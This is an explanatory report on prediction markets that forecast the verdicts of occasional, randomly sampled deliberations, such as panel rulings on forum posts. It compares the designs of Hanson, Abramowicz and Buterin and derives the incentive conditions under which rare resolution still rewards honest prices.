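# Prediction markets resolved by deliberation on a random sample of questions

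## Betting on what a careful deliberation would conclude

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on the answer to a question, so the price of a contract serves as a forecast. Most prediction markets concern events that anyone can check afterwards, such as the winner of an election. Some proposals use them for questions of judgement, such as whether a comment breaks a forum's rules or which of two policies is wiser. Traders bet on what a person or panel would conclude after careful deliberation. The organisers then hold that deliberation for only a few randomly chosen questions and rely on the market price for the rest.

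The arrangement is meant to save money. Suppose a forum's moderators want to decide whether to take down each of 1,000 disputed posts. A panel can judge a post properly for $500, which might pay five people $50 an hour to spend two hours each reading the thread, hearing from the author and the complainant, and arguing before they vote. Judging every post this way would cost $500,000, but the forum has only $10,000, enough for 20 posts. Spreading that money evenly would leave $10 a post, which buys twelve minutes of one person's time. *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (Christiano, 2016) describes a similar setting, in which a trusted moderator judges a small number of comments and a machine-learning model predicts the remaining judgements.

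A *considered verdict* is the answer that a named person or panel gives after a specified careful deliberation. The forum has to specify both the panel and the procedure, because other people might well answer differently, as might the same five people if they had ten minutes instead of two hours.

### Turning beliefs into a price

The forum creates a contract for each post that pays $1 if the panel's verdict is "yes, take it down" and nothing if the verdict is "no". *Resolution* means fixing the official answer to a question and paying the traders accordingly. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 70% chance of a yes verdict and the contract costs 40 cents. She expects to make an average of 30 cents on each contract she buys at that price, and she keeps buying as her purchases push the price up towards 70 cents. Chen and Pennock (2010) explain in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, a survey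 of the field, that a risk-neutral trader (one who cares only about average winnings) buys when the price is below her probability and sells when it is above. When many people do this, the price approximates a continuously updated consensus forecast.

Prediction markets have a good record on ordinary events. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, reports that the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange for bets on elections, were more accurate than major opinion polls in 451 of nearly 600 comparisons. Internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight, even though the official forecasters worked later and could see the market prices. In both cases the outcome was a published number, so these results alone are only weak evidence of how well traders can forecast what a panel will conclude.

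A forecasting contest can do the same job without any trading. Each forecaster reports a probability p that the verdict will be yes, and the organisers pay a score once they know the verdict. They need a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting what he or she believes. The best-known example is the quadratic score, which Brier introduced in 1950. One version of it is

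1 − (y − p)²

where y is 1 for a yes verdict and 0 for a no. For a forecaster who believes the chance of a yes is 70%, it works out as follows.

| Report p | Score if yes | Score if no | Expected score at a belief of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is r and reports p expects a score of 1 − r(1 − r) − (p − r)². The report affects only the last term, so the expected score is highest when p equals r. The simpler rule 1 − |y − p| would reward exaggeration, because a forecaster whose true belief is 0.70 would expect a score of 0.58 from reporting 0.70 but a score of 0.70 from reporting 1.00.

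Scoring rules work even with a single forecaster, but when several forecasters submit different probabilities for the same post, the organisers have to combine them. Hanson calls the literature on how to do this "mostly discouraging". A market produces a single number, so the organisers can skip this step.

### The automated market maker

An ordinary exchange would probably fail on the forum's posts because it needs a seller for every buyer, and hardly anyone will be watching post number 613. Hanson describes the extreme case, in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing about it. Nobody will take the other side of that person's bet, so the information never reaches the price. A *thin market* is one with so few traders or so little money that a small trade moves the price and errors may go uncorrected. Chen and Pennock (2012),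 in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, point out that traders have little reason to post offers in a thin market, because an offer reveals what the trader knows and brings little chance of a gain. The underlying theoretical result is Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem, which implies that traders who only want to make money from each other should decline every bet, since anyone eager to take the other side probably knows something they do not.

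An *automated market maker* avoids the problem with a subsidy. It is a program that always quotes a price and will trade at that price, so one informed person is enough to move the forecast. The program loses money on average to people who know more than its current price reflects, and a sponsor covers the loss, in effect paying for their information.

The standard design derives from scoring rules. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson 2007) describes a market in which anyone can replace the current forecast if they pay the previous forecaster's score and collect the score for the new forecast. Because each payment cancels against the next, the sponsor owes only the difference between the scores of the last and opening forecasts, however many people take part.

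In practice the program sells shares, which comes to the same thing. Let A be the number of yes shares that traders hold and B the number of no shares. The program keeps track of the quantity

C = L × ln(e^(A/L) + e^(B/L))

and charges each trader the amount by which his or her trade raises C. The price of a yes share at any moment is e^(A/L) / (e^(A/L) + e^(B/L)), which starts at 0.50 when nobody holds anything and rises as traders buy yes. The yes and no prices always add up to 1. The constant L sets the depth of the market, meaning how much money it takes to move the price.

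With L at $100, the trader who thinks a yes verdict is 70% likely can raise the price of a yes share from $0.50 to $0.70 by buying 84.73 shares for $51.08. If the verdict is yes, she collects $84.73, a profit of $33.65, and if it is no, she loses her $51.08. By her own estimate, she expects to gain $8.23. She would not push the price to $0.75, because the extra shares would cost more than the $0.70 she thinks each is worth.

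The sponsor's loss is capped. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on a market maker for combined bets, gives the loss as L times the logarithm of the ratio of the closing price to the opening price, using the price of the outcome that occurs. The closing price cannot exceed 1, so the sponsor of a yes/no question that opens at 0.50 can lose at most L ln 2, or about 0.69 L. For L = $100 that is $69.31, and the sponsor loses the full amount only if traders become certain of the right answer. Choosing L is harder than computing the cap, and Chen and Pennock, in their survey, call the choice "more art than science". If L is too small, a few shares swing the price, and if it is too large, even heavy trading barely moves it.

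Not all of the largest exchanges work this way. Wang and Yu's (2026) tutorial, *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, lists Polymarket as the global leader by volume and describes it as an order book, which matches buyers with sellers. An order book suits a few popular questions with many traders on both sides, but a market on a thousand forum posts would probably need the subsidised program.

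### One round from opening to payment

On Monday the forum opens a market on each of the 1,000 posts, each with a starting price of 0.50 and L set to $100. Some traders will read individual threads closely, and others may look for patterns across hundreds of posts, such as a type of complaint that the panel usually rejects. On Sunday night the forum closes trading and records the last price of every market.

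The forum waits until then to draw 20 posts by lot. Each post's chance of being drawn is the *resolution rate*, q, which here is 20/1,000, or 0.02. The panel deliberates and votes on each of the 20. Say post 212 is among them and the panel decides that it should come down. The forum pays $1 for every yes share in post 212 and nothing for the no shares. It also follows the panel's verdict and removes the post, whatever the market price was.

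The other 980 markets are *void*, meaning the forum cancels them and returns all stakes. A trader who put $51.08 into post 613 gets $51.08 back. But the forum still uses the last price of post 613 as its answer. If that price was 0.83, the moderators take the post down because the panel would probably have done so. A last price near 0.50 is much less useful, because it could mean that traders expected a divided panel or that nobody looked at the post.

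Traders bet before the forum draws the 20 posts, so any of the 1,000 might count. If the forum had drawn and announced the 20 on Monday, traders would have had no reason to think about the other 980. A void market returns their money, so they win or lose only if the panel judges the post, and they have to forecast the verdict in that case. Because the draw is random, the 20 judged posts are a fair sample of the 1,000. If the forum's *selection rule*, the procedure that decides which questions go to deliberation, favoured posts with angry complainants, traders would have to forecast verdicts on those posts, and the same prices would be a poorer guide to posts without them.

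### Truth, verdict and consensus

A price can track at least three different things, as the forum example shows. Suppose the forum bans false medical claims, and post 613 claims that a certain food additive damages the liver. One trader, a toxicologist, has read an obscure study and is 90% sure that the claim is true, so she puts the chance that the post really breaks the rule at 10%. But she doubts that five lay panellists will find the study or follow it in two hours, so she puts the chance of a yes verdict at 60%. Other traders, who have read only the headline, have shown that they will pay up to 80 cents for a yes share.

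If the contract paid according to the truth, she would sell until the price fell to 0.10. The forum's contract pays according to the verdict, so she stops trading at 0.60. If she only wanted to buy cheaply and resell to the others before Sunday, she would go by 0.80. The three numbers correspond to the truth, the considered verdict and the consensus, and a contract can reward a trader for predicting one of these while the forum believes it is learning another.

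The case for paying on the panel's verdict is that even people who think the verdict is wrong can agree on what it was. Hanson assumes, in setting out his market maker, that "we can someday verify the variable values with little controversy". The panel's vote meets that condition, but whether an online comment deserves removal does not, and for some moral and political questions people disagree about whether there is a fact to verify at all. The drawback is that the forecasts inherit the panel's mistakes. A skilled trader who knows that the panel tends to misread sarcasm will earn money by betting on the misreading. More time and better evidence may bring the verdict closer to the truth, and the forum can provide both because it asks for so few verdicts.

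Some payment schemes do without verdicts. *Peer prediction* scores each person's report against other people's reports. Wang and Yu class it as a method for questions whose answers nobody can verify, and scoring rules and prediction markets as methods for questions whose answers can be verified. Chen and Pennock explain in their survey that under certain conditions peer prediction makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that honesty is each person's best response as long as everyone else is honest. That is a serious limitation for the forum, because if most participants report a hasty first impression, a scheme that pays for agreement may reward the next participant for guessing that impression. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, a research plan for markets in linked arguments, Brown and McCormick (2026) concluded that markets that resolve without an outside answer elicit the truth only if all participants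 start from the same probabilities before they receive their private information. People who argue over forum posts seldom start from the same probabilities. Occasional deliberation provides an outside verdict to check traders' predictions against, though only for 20 posts in 1,000.

Whether 20 are enough depends on three questions. One is whether traders will still bet honestly when so few questions are resolved. The best price for a trader to set may change if verdicts are very rare or if she can profit from resale. Even when resolution is certain, the market maker guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only for someone who trades once. Chen and Pennock note that a repeat trader may gain by misleading the others first and correcting their errors later.

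Traders may also have too little incentive to make the prices informative. The trader who expected to gain $8.23 from moving a price to 0.70 was assuming that the panel would judge the post. If the chance of that is 2%, her expected gain is about 16 cents, which is too little to justify much reading.

The last concern is whether an interested party can manipulate the prices. Suppose the true chance of a yes verdict on some post is 70%, the price is 0.70, and the post's author wants it to stay up. With L at $100, he can push the price down to 0.30 for $84.73, and 98% of the time there will be no verdict and he will get the money back. If no one trades against him, his expected loss is about 68 cents. Whoever pushes the price back up expects to gain the same 68 cents. Because verdicts are rare, manipulation costs little and other traders have little incentive to correct it.

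## The main proposals and how they differ

The forum in the example returns all stakes on posts that its panel never judges, so a trader expects to earn little from correcting a price. The published designs differ on how to treat those stakes, who should deliberate, and whether the price should settle a question or only inform the people who settle it.

### Gambling the pot to pay a judge

*Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990) proposed betting markets on disputed scientific questions, such as whether continents drift. Hanson thought that universities reward researchers for being popular with insiders, and that betting would reward them for being right. Someone has to be paid to decide which answer is right, so whoever writes a question arranges in advance for a judging organisation to study it on a given date and issue a verdict. The verdict can be partial. If the judges assign 98%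 to one answer, contracts on that answer pay 98% of their face value.

The judges' fee comes out of the stakes, up to a cap, and small markets cannot afford it. In Hanson's example, John and Mary have each bet $5 on whether it will rain next Monday. The cap is 10% of the $10 pot, or $1, but the meteorologist judging it charges $5. Hanson's remedy is the *audit lottery*, for which he cites a textbook on law and economics. The organisers gamble the whole $10 with an outside party for a chance at $50. If they lose, both contracts become worthless and nobody needs a judge. If they win, 10% of the new pot covers the meteorologist's $5 fee, and the other $45 goes to whoever was right about the rain.

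At fair odds the gamble succeeds one time in five, so the person who was right can expect a fifth of $45, or $9, the same as with a meteorologist who charged $1 and was certain to judge. The lottery is an example of *inverse-probability scaling*, which multiplies the payoff of a resolved question by 1/q so that its expected value is the same as if resolution were certain. If the forum used it, the trader who moved a price to 0.70 would again expect to gain $8.23 (before fees) instead of 16 cents. But by her own estimate she would lose her $51.08 on 98.6% of such bets and collect $4,236.50 on the rest.

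Hanson says risk aversion is the main limit on the method, since most people prefer a one in a thousand chance of a thousand dollars to a one in a billion chance of a billion dollars. He would let traders insure themselves by betting on the other side of the same lottery.

The lottery also favors questions that attract more money. With the same fee and cap, a market holding $25 would reach the judge half the time, and one holding $50 would always reach her. Hanson would have been happy with very few verdicts. Because judging takes a share of the stakes, traders have a reason to sell before the judging date, which he compares to settling out of court. He expected people to gradually leave a market as a controversy faded, and he wanted judges mainly to discourage self-deception and bluffing. He also limited the idea to questions on which opinions should converge with enough study. He expected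 physics to do well by that standard and religion and morals to do badly.

### A market that makes the decision

Michael Abramowicz, a law professor at George Washington University, designed what he calls a *normative prediction market* for questions of policy and value. It forecasts what a later decision maker will judge best. *Michael Abramowicz, Guest-Blogging*, a post introducing his book *Predictocracy* on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, presents this as the book's most ambitious idea. He sets it out in five steps in a 2008 post on the same blog.

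1. The group opens a subsidised market on what an evaluator would decide, if the lot falls on this question.
2. The group does what the market predicts.
3. A computer picks a random number between 0 and 1. If it is above 0.10, all traders get their money back.
4. Otherwise the group picks a person at random from its members. That person hears detailed arguments, writes a detailed explanation and announces what he or she would have decided.
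5. The group pays the traders according to that announcement.

The group acts in step 2, before it knows whether anyone will deliberate. In the forum example, the moderators followed the panel whenever it had ruled, but here the evaluator's opinion determines only the traders' payouts. If the market favours building a bridge and the evaluator later concludes that the bridge was a mistake, the bridge stays and the people who bet on it lose their money.

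Abramowicz describes legislatures and trials by prediction market as dramatic illustrations, and writes that he would not rewrite the Constitution. For practical use, he suggests private organisations, or a milder version in which the market's forecast is only a recommendation.

### Betting on what a moderator would say

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thought people had pitched prediction markets too often for large decisions, such as whether to bail out the banks. In *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets You Might Not Have Thought About* (2015), he suggested trying them on decisions worth a few hundred dollars, or even ten cents. His example is a version of Reddit on which every upvote or downvote is a bet. Anyone who posts a comment must open its market by betting that the comment is good. In 99% of cases, the market only moves comments with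 high prices up the page. In the other 1%, a panel votes on the comment, and the bettors win or lose according to how well they predicted the vote.

The compulsory first bet serves the same purpose as a sponsor's subsidy. Buterin notes that it is equivalent to a security deposit that other people can challenge. Someone who writes good comments risks little, while a spammer puts up money that others can win.

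Buterin returned to the idea in *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (Buterin, 2018), this time to remove spam, scams and impersonations. A moderator, whom he calls Doug, can review fewer than one post in 10,000 and may take a day or two on each. Users bet for or against a post at even odds, and their software hides any post with more money against it than for it. If Doug never reviews the post, everyone gets a refund. If he does, the program reduces the larger side's bets to match the smaller side's total. With 40 units of currency in favour and 30 against, each supporter risks only three quarters of their bet.

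Buterin left a subsidy out of this market because a spammer could publish something that is sure to be removed, bet against it and collect the sponsor's money. The forum in the earlier example is open to this trick. Its market maker loses up to $69.31 on a post that the panel judges, so at a resolution rate of 2% a spammer could expect to make up to $1.39 from each such post.

Several readers replied that leaving out the subsidy creates another difficulty. If a post is plainly spam, nobody will bet in its favour, so those who bet against it win nothing. Buterin answered that spammers would still back their own posts to keep them visible a little longer, and that their losses would pay everyone else. He accepted that this could never eliminate successful manipulation, because once it had disappeared there would be no reward for opposing it. A reader who was running an experimental version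 on r/ethtrader, a Reddit forum, expected this to be a problem in practice, since most bets against spam would go unopposed but still cost a transaction fee. Buterin's suggestions include making each author stake about 50 cents on their post, which brings back the compulsory bet of 2015.

Even odds also give bettors no reason to bet early, although speed is a main reason to moderate by market. An automated market maker would give early bettors the best prices, but someone has to fund it. Buterin's compromise is to start with bets at slightly worse than even odds and use the difference to fund a market maker once enough money has come in.

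Both versions allow some posts to have a higher chance of review than others. Buterin suggests that this chance could rise with the amount of money on a post. This would make manipulation more expensive, because spending more to move a price would also raise the chance of being caught by a moderator. Other traders would also have more reason to look at the posts where money is moving. However, anyone who used the judged posts to measure the market's accuracy would have to correct for the unequal chances of review.

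A forum might go further and send its moderators only the posts on which people disagree most. One reply to Buterin describes such a scheme, in which each side must double the other's stake to stay in, and a human judge enters only when the stake reaches 1,000 tokens. This puts judges where they are most useful, but they never see a mistake that nobody contests. A random draw could still select such a mistake for review.

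The machine-learning model in Christiano's moderation proposal could also set the market's opening odds on each post, and people would bet only where they thought those odds were wrong. Traders would then have less to correct, so the forum would pay them less.

By 2024 Buterin was calling the wider field "info finance". Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes his definition of it as a discipline that starts from "a fact that you want to know" and designs a market to draw out the information. The part that concerns this report is what he calls *distilled human judgement*, in which a market approximates a trusted but costly human process that people run only occasionally. His essay, which Coinlive's *From prediction markets to info finance* reproduces, also addresses the problem that skilled people will not spend hours on a market in which they can make a few hundred dollars at most.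 Buterin expects AI traders to do the work so cheaply that a market with $10 in it could give a fairly good answer, and any subsidy would be small. If he is right, an expected gain of 16 cents might pay for a program to read a forum thread, though not for a person to do so. But traders that all run on similar models might make similar mistakes, leaving nobody to bet against them.

### Better judges, used less often

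Judging only a few questions lets the organisers require more careful judgments. Suppose a reviewer has 400 hours to score 100 research papers, or four hours for each. If forecasters predict all 100 scores and she reviews only ten papers, chosen at random, she can spend 40 hours on each. This would also work with a forecasting contest instead of a market. The forecasters might also write summaries to help her, although a forecaster who has already committed to a prediction has an incentive to write a summary that favours it.

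Hanson also argues for making fewer but better judgements on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He suspects that a market's estimate of a high-quality judgement is often better than a low-quality judgement made directly. In the post, he responds to the complaint that prediction markets don't explain their prices. He proposes a contest for the best explanation, in which a judge compares only two entries, however many people take part.

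Anyone can enter by posting a bond, and traders buy shares that pay $1 if a particular entry wins. After the deadline, the organiser takes the entry with the highest price as the answer. The contest then continues to determine which shares pay. The organiser picks a random moment within a final period, such as a day, and draws two entries, using the prices at that moment as the chances of drawing each one. The same entry can be drawn twice. A judge picks the better of the two. Anyone who entered before the winner can then claim that the winner copied their work, but forfeits the bond if the claim fails. The final winner receives a prize, and the organiser pays only for the prize and one comparison.

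Hanson says that he has not proved that this works, but simple arithmetic shows why it might. Let p be an entry's price, and let a be the chance that the judge prefers it to a rival drawn by price. The entry wins for certain if it comes up twice, which has probability p². It wins with probability a if it comes up once, which has probability 2p(1 − p). A trader who buys a share at price p therefore expects a profit of

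p² + 2ap(1 − p) − p = (2a − 1)p(1 − p)

which is positive whenever the judge would prefer the entry more than half the time. At a price of $0.30 and an 80% chance of beating a rival, the expected profit is 12.6 cents a share. Traders should keep buying such entries and selling the ones that the judge would usually reject, until one price is close to $1. This leaves out disputes about copying. It also says nothing about whether the judge's favourite is correct, and a reader of the post objected that the contest would find the most satisfying explanation, which could differ from the most accurate or informative one.

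That makes the choice of judge very important, and Hanson's *Meta Jury Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, addresses that choice. Hanson uses "jury" for any group that must choose from a fixed set of options, including a single judge or a chief executive with stock options. To get a quick and cheap ruling, he would immediately open a market on what a randomly chosen jury with plenty of time and money would conclude much later, if anyone convened it. He would use such markets for questions ranging from official policies to who is to blame in a relationship. Another market could then forecast whether a still better jury would agree. In 1990 he had proposed something similar for his scientific judges, who would hold contracts that paid off if a later and more expensive panel upheld their rulings.

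Hanson would choose among juries first by calibration, which means that things a jury calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Among well-calibrated juries he prefers the most confident. Calibration can only be measured against known facts, and many disputes offer none, so for those he suggests looking at consistency. The organisers would estimate how much the rulings of similar juries differ, and move step by step towards the kind of jury whose rulings are closest to those of similar juries. He claims only that such a jury is "plausibly" more accurate, and the caution is justified because juries that share a prejudice will also agree with one another.

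A comment on the post describes how the market could fail even with a good jury. Suppose 99% of defendants would accept a plea bargain to avoid a likely conviction, and the other 1% are guilty and want a trial for the publicity. Juries correctly convict everyone who goes to trial, so traders learn to predict a conviction every time. Any other defendant then sees that the market puts conviction near certainty, and takes the bargain. The market is right about every case that goes to trial, but it may be badly wrong about the cases that settle, which no one checks. A random draw prevents this only if the parties cannot leave the pool before the draw. The commenter considered forcing a random sample of settled cases to trial, but noted that a defendant who has already made a deal has little reason to fight.

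### The designs side by side

| Design | Who deliberates | What reaches a judge | Stakes on the rest | Who pays | What the price does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit lottery (1990) | A judging organisation named in advance | Markets that can afford the fee or win a gamble for it | Lost in the gamble | Traders, through a deduction | Serves as a public measure of opinion |
| Normative prediction market | One random member of the group | One decision in ten, at random | Returned | A sponsor, through a subsidy | Decides, or advises in the milder version |
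| Reddit-style market (2015) | A panel, possibly the whole community | One comment in 100, or more often where betting is heavy | Market discarded | Losing bettors, including commenters | Ranks comments |
| Spam market (2018) | Doug, or an organisation in his place | Under one post in 10,000, at random or by amount bet | Returned | Losing bettors | Hides posts |
| Contest for explanations | One trusted judge | One pair of entries in every contest | No refund; losing shares pay nothing | The organiser | Chooses the entry to use |
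| Meta jury market | A well-funded jury, after a long delay | A share that Hanson leaves open | Returned, because bets are conditional | Left open | Supplies the immediate ruling |

Of these proposals, only the audit lottery preserves the average reward for a correct bet when few questions reach a judge. Refunds reduce that average reward but spare traders a long streak of losses.

The designs also differ in how well they guard against a judge who bets. Doug could bet and then rule in his own favour, so Buterin would replace him with a DAO, an organisation whose many members vote under rules that a blockchain enforces. Its members would find it harder to conspire, and its votes would be easier to predict. Abramowicz's evaluator has no such opportunity, because nobody knows who the evaluator will be until trading has closed.

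### Can one random judge stand for a whole group?

Choosing the evaluator late also gives Abramowicz his main argument for letting the price decide. He starts from a trade-off every large group faces. If all members vote on every decision, the result represents them, but most vote with little information. A smaller body can study the matter, but its members may not think like the rest. Existing institutions compromise in different ways. For example, they let a panel of three judges settle a point of law but not set national policy.

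He argues that a normative prediction market avoids the trade-off. Evaluations are so rare that the group can ask a lot of each evaluator, and the subsidy also pays traders to inform themselves. The traders do not know which evaluators the group will pick, so they have to average over the opinions of everyone it might pick.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people is considering closing its main street to cars. Today 3,500 residents would support the closure, but 6,000 would after hearing the arguments for two days. If traders know this, a contract that pays $1 if a random resident says yes after those two days will sell for $0.60. The town closes the street whenever the price is above $0.50, so it follows the view that most residents would reach after two days of study, although at most one of them does the studying. An ordinary vote would have kept the cars, and letting the random resident decide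 would have had a 40% chance of keeping them. Abramowicz can therefore say that a foolish evaluator does no harm, because the policy depends on the average expected opinion, which one person's opinion barely affects.

However, the traders must know the figure of 6,000, which nobody ever observes. They see only one resident's yes or no, on one decision in ten. A trader who correctly values the contract at $0.60 and buys it at $0.50 will still lose 40% of the time when the town draws that decision, so it takes a long time to tell whether a trader is skilled. Abramowicz acknowledges that his argument depends on prediction markets being accurate enough. A panel of several random residents would make each verdict depend less on chance, but would cost more.

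Averaging also works less well when the answer is an amount. Suppose that 99% of residents would, on reflection, spend $1 million on a park and 1% would spend $100 million. The average is $1.99 million, nearly twice what almost everyone wants. The town could avoid this by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about whether to spend at least a given sum.

Abramowicz concedes that "an informed dolt is still a dolt," and suggests drawing the evaluators from a body of experts selected by indirectly elected representatives. This would probably improve the verdicts, but the price would then reflect the experts' views, bringing back the trade-off the town was trying to escape. He also suggests delaying evaluations by a decade or so to even out any temporary imbalance among the evaluators. Traders would then have to guess how opinion will change in ten years, which may have little to do with what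 the town wants now.

Buterin would not use his market for decisions like this one. He limits it to unambiguously malicious posts, and says that on more subjective matters a vote should measure what the community thinks, not what it expects a moderator to think. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of judge. Doug's views are his own, whereas a forecast about a random resident estimates what residents in general would think. But residents have not yet formed that opinion. The 6,500 people who oppose the closure today would lose because traders expect many of them to change their minds, and the town could only ever show them one neighbour's opinion.

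A council that closes a street can explain why, and opponents can answer the explanation. Under Abramowicz's five steps, the town would close the street based on a market price, without giving reasons at the time. Only one decision in ten would be explained later, and the explanation might support the opposite of what the town did. Hanson's contest could provide an explanation for each decision, but the town would have to pay a prize and a judge's fee every time.

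The milder version, in which the market is only advisory, answers this objection best. Council members would see the price, decide for themselves and defend the decision in public. The traders' incentives would hardly change, because the contract's payout depends on the evaluator's judgment, not on what the council does. The evaluator would still have to be independent. An evaluator who is asked whether the town should have closed a street, years after everyone has become used to walking in it, may endorse whatever the council did. Traders who expect that will bet on the council's decision instead of on its merits.

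## Theory: when rare resolution still rewards honest prices

Traders in most of these designs know that a judge will probably never look at the question they are betting on. They should still set the same price as if a verdict were certain, as long as the organisers choose which questions to judge independently of the answers.

### Why the best report does not depend on the resolution rate

Suppose the forum finds the money to judge 50 of its 1,000 posts, which raises q to 5%. It runs a forecasting contest with the quadratic score and pays only on the posts that the panel judges. One forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that the panel would remove a certain post. If the panel were sure to judge it, she would expect a score of 0.79 for reporting 0.70 and 0.75 for reporting 0.50, a difference of 0.04. At a resolution rate of 5%, she expects 0.0395 and 0.0375. The difference shrinks to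 0.002, but the honest report of 0.70 still gives her the highest expected score.

Write m for her belief and p for her report. Her expected payment is

q × [1 − m(1 − m) − (p − m)²]

and because q multiplies the whole expression, the best p is m whether q is 1 or 0.05. She does not even need to know q. Two forecasters who disagree about how many posts the panel will judge still have the same reason to report what they believe.

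The argument covers every proper scoring rule. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a forecaster's expected payoff, G, as the sum of the scores her report would earn under each outcome, weighted by the probability she gives that outcome. If a post is judged with probability q and the forum pays a fixed amount k when it isn't, she expects qG + (1 − q)k, and the report that maximises G also maximises this. The amount k can be zero, but it must not depend on the report. If the forum instead paid forecasters for matching the closing price on the 95% of posts that go unjudged, they would be guessing what the crowd thinks on those posts.

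The resolution rate q must be above zero. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) distinguishes a proper rule, under which no report beats the honest one, from a strictly proper rule, under which the honest report beats all others. When q is zero, every report earns k, so the payment is still proper, but a forecaster loses nothing by reporting a random number. Any positive q makes the payment strictly proper, although the reward may be too small to justify much effort.

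The same reasoning applies to a market that returns stakes on unjudged posts. A trader who buys a yes share at price p expects to gain m − p if the panel judges the post and nothing otherwise, so her expected profit is q(m − p), which is positive exactly when m is above p. If her belief is 70% and the price is 40 cents, a resolution rate of 5% cuts her expected profit from 30 cents a share to 1.5 cents, but she still buys until the price reaches 70 cents.

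These calculations assume that she is risk-neutral. A risk-averse forecaster might move her report towards 0.50, where the quadratic score is 0.75 whatever the verdict. Rare resolution does not make this worse, because her report affects her payoff only when the panel meets, and then she faces the same gamble as before. But if the forum multiplied payoffs by 1/q to restore the average reward, as in Hanson's audit lottery, the gamble would be larger and she might move her report further.

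Refunds also have to cover resale. The toxicologist in the earlier example puts the chance of a yes verdict at 60%, but other traders will pay 80 cents for a yes share. If she buys a share at 40 cents and can resell it at 80 cents, keeping the profit even when the forum voids the market, she makes 40 cents for certain. Holding the share for the verdict earns her an average of 1 cent, because the market has a 5% chance of resolving and she expects to gain 20 cents if it does. Under that rule, traders would care almost entirely about what other traders will pay. If the forum instead reverses every trade in a void market, reselling earns an average of 2 cents and holding earns 1 cent. That ratio is the same as when resolution is certain, so she is still tempted to resell, but no more than in an ordinary market.

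### What the forum has to guarantee

The derivation assumes that q, a post's chance of selection, is the same whether the panel would say yes or no, given everything traders can see about the post. The forum can still openly favour some kinds of post. For example, it could judge one medical post in ten and one political post in fifty, because traders know which rate applies and the draw within each group is random.

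The draw still has to come after trading closes, and nobody should be able to foresee or rig it. A trader who knew on Saturday that the forum would not draw post 613 could move its price without risking any money. A trader who could cancel a draw after hearing which way the panel was leaning could make a profit. She could pay 90 cents for yes shares in a post that the panel will probably keep, collect $1 on the rare yes verdict, and otherwise cancel the draw and get a refund. The forum could guard against this by announcing in advance a formula that turns the numbers from a public lottery, held after the market closes, into a list of posts.

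News that arrives between the close and the panel's meeting doesn't weaken the incentive to price honestly. If a new study of the food additive appears on Tuesday, it may change the verdict on post 613, but it cannot change whether the panel meets. Traders on Sunday just had to allow for that possibility.

The panel must also reach its verdict without being swayed by the price. Suppose its chance of voting yes starts at 0.70 and moves halfway towards the forecast it sees. A forecaster who reports 1.00 raises that chance to 0.85 and expects a score of 0.85, compared with 0.79 if she honestly reports 0.70.

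### Noisy and biased judges

Five panellists may reach a verdict that another five would not. This kind of noise does not distort the forecasters' incentives, because m is the chance that a panel will say yes and already allows for who happens to be on it. The point is easiest to see if the panel gives each post a grade v between 0 and 1 instead of voting. A forecaster who reports p then expects a quadratic score of

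1 − (variance of v) − (p − average of v)²

The variance in grades lowers a forecaster's expected score by the same amount whatever she reports. If the grades for a post would average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the variance lowers every forecaster's score by 0.04 on average, and 0.70 is still the best report. It also means the forum will need more verdicts to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

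With yes-or-no verdicts, noise also pulls the honest price towards 50%. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a post breaks the rules, and the panel gets the answer wrong at random 10% of the time. The chance of a yes verdict, and so the honest price, is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. That is still above 50%, and a forum that knows the error rate can work back to 70%.

A biased panel can do more damage because it can push a price across the threshold for removal. Suppose the panel gives a yes verdict to every post that breaks the rules, but also to 20% of those that do not. A post with a 45% chance of breaking the rules then has a 56% chance of a yes verdict (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.20). Traders who know about the bias will price it in, and the moderators will take the post down. Judging all 1,000 posts would not help, since every verdict would have the same bias. The forum would have to find better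 judges or give the current ones more time.

### When hidden information decides what the panel sees

Now suppose traders face 100 posts they cannot tell apart. The chance of a yes verdict is 20% for each of the 80 routine posts and 70% for each of the 20 contested ones, so the honest price for every post is 30 cents. The moderators, unlike the traders, can see how many users have complained privately, and they draw contested posts four times as often as routine ones.

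| | Routine posts | Contested posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Chance of a yes verdict | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of selection | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Expected number judged | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Multiplier that corrects the price | 20 | 5 | |

Half of the judged posts are contested, so a yes share pays out on 45% of the judged posts, and traders bid the price up to 45 cents. That price is a correct forecast for the posts on which they win or lose money. But the forum uses their prices for the other 92 posts, and the panel would remove only about 29% of those.

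Inverse-probability scaling fixes this by multiplying gains and losses by 20 on routine posts and by 5 on contested ones. Each of the 100 posts then has the same weight in a trader's expected profit, which is 0.30 − p per share, so the price returns to 30 cents. Only the ratio between the two multipliers matters for honesty, so the forum could instead leave bets on routine posts at face value and settle a quarter of each bet on a contested post, refunding the rest. Traders would expect smaller profits than with full scaling, but the honest price would still be 30 cents and nobody would have to put up more money.

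The problem arises only because the moderators use information that traders lack. If traders could see the complaints, they would price routine posts at 20 cents and contested ones at 70, and the unequal draw would do no harm. Scaling also requires dividing by each post's chance of selection, which the moderators don't know if they just pick the posts that look interesting.

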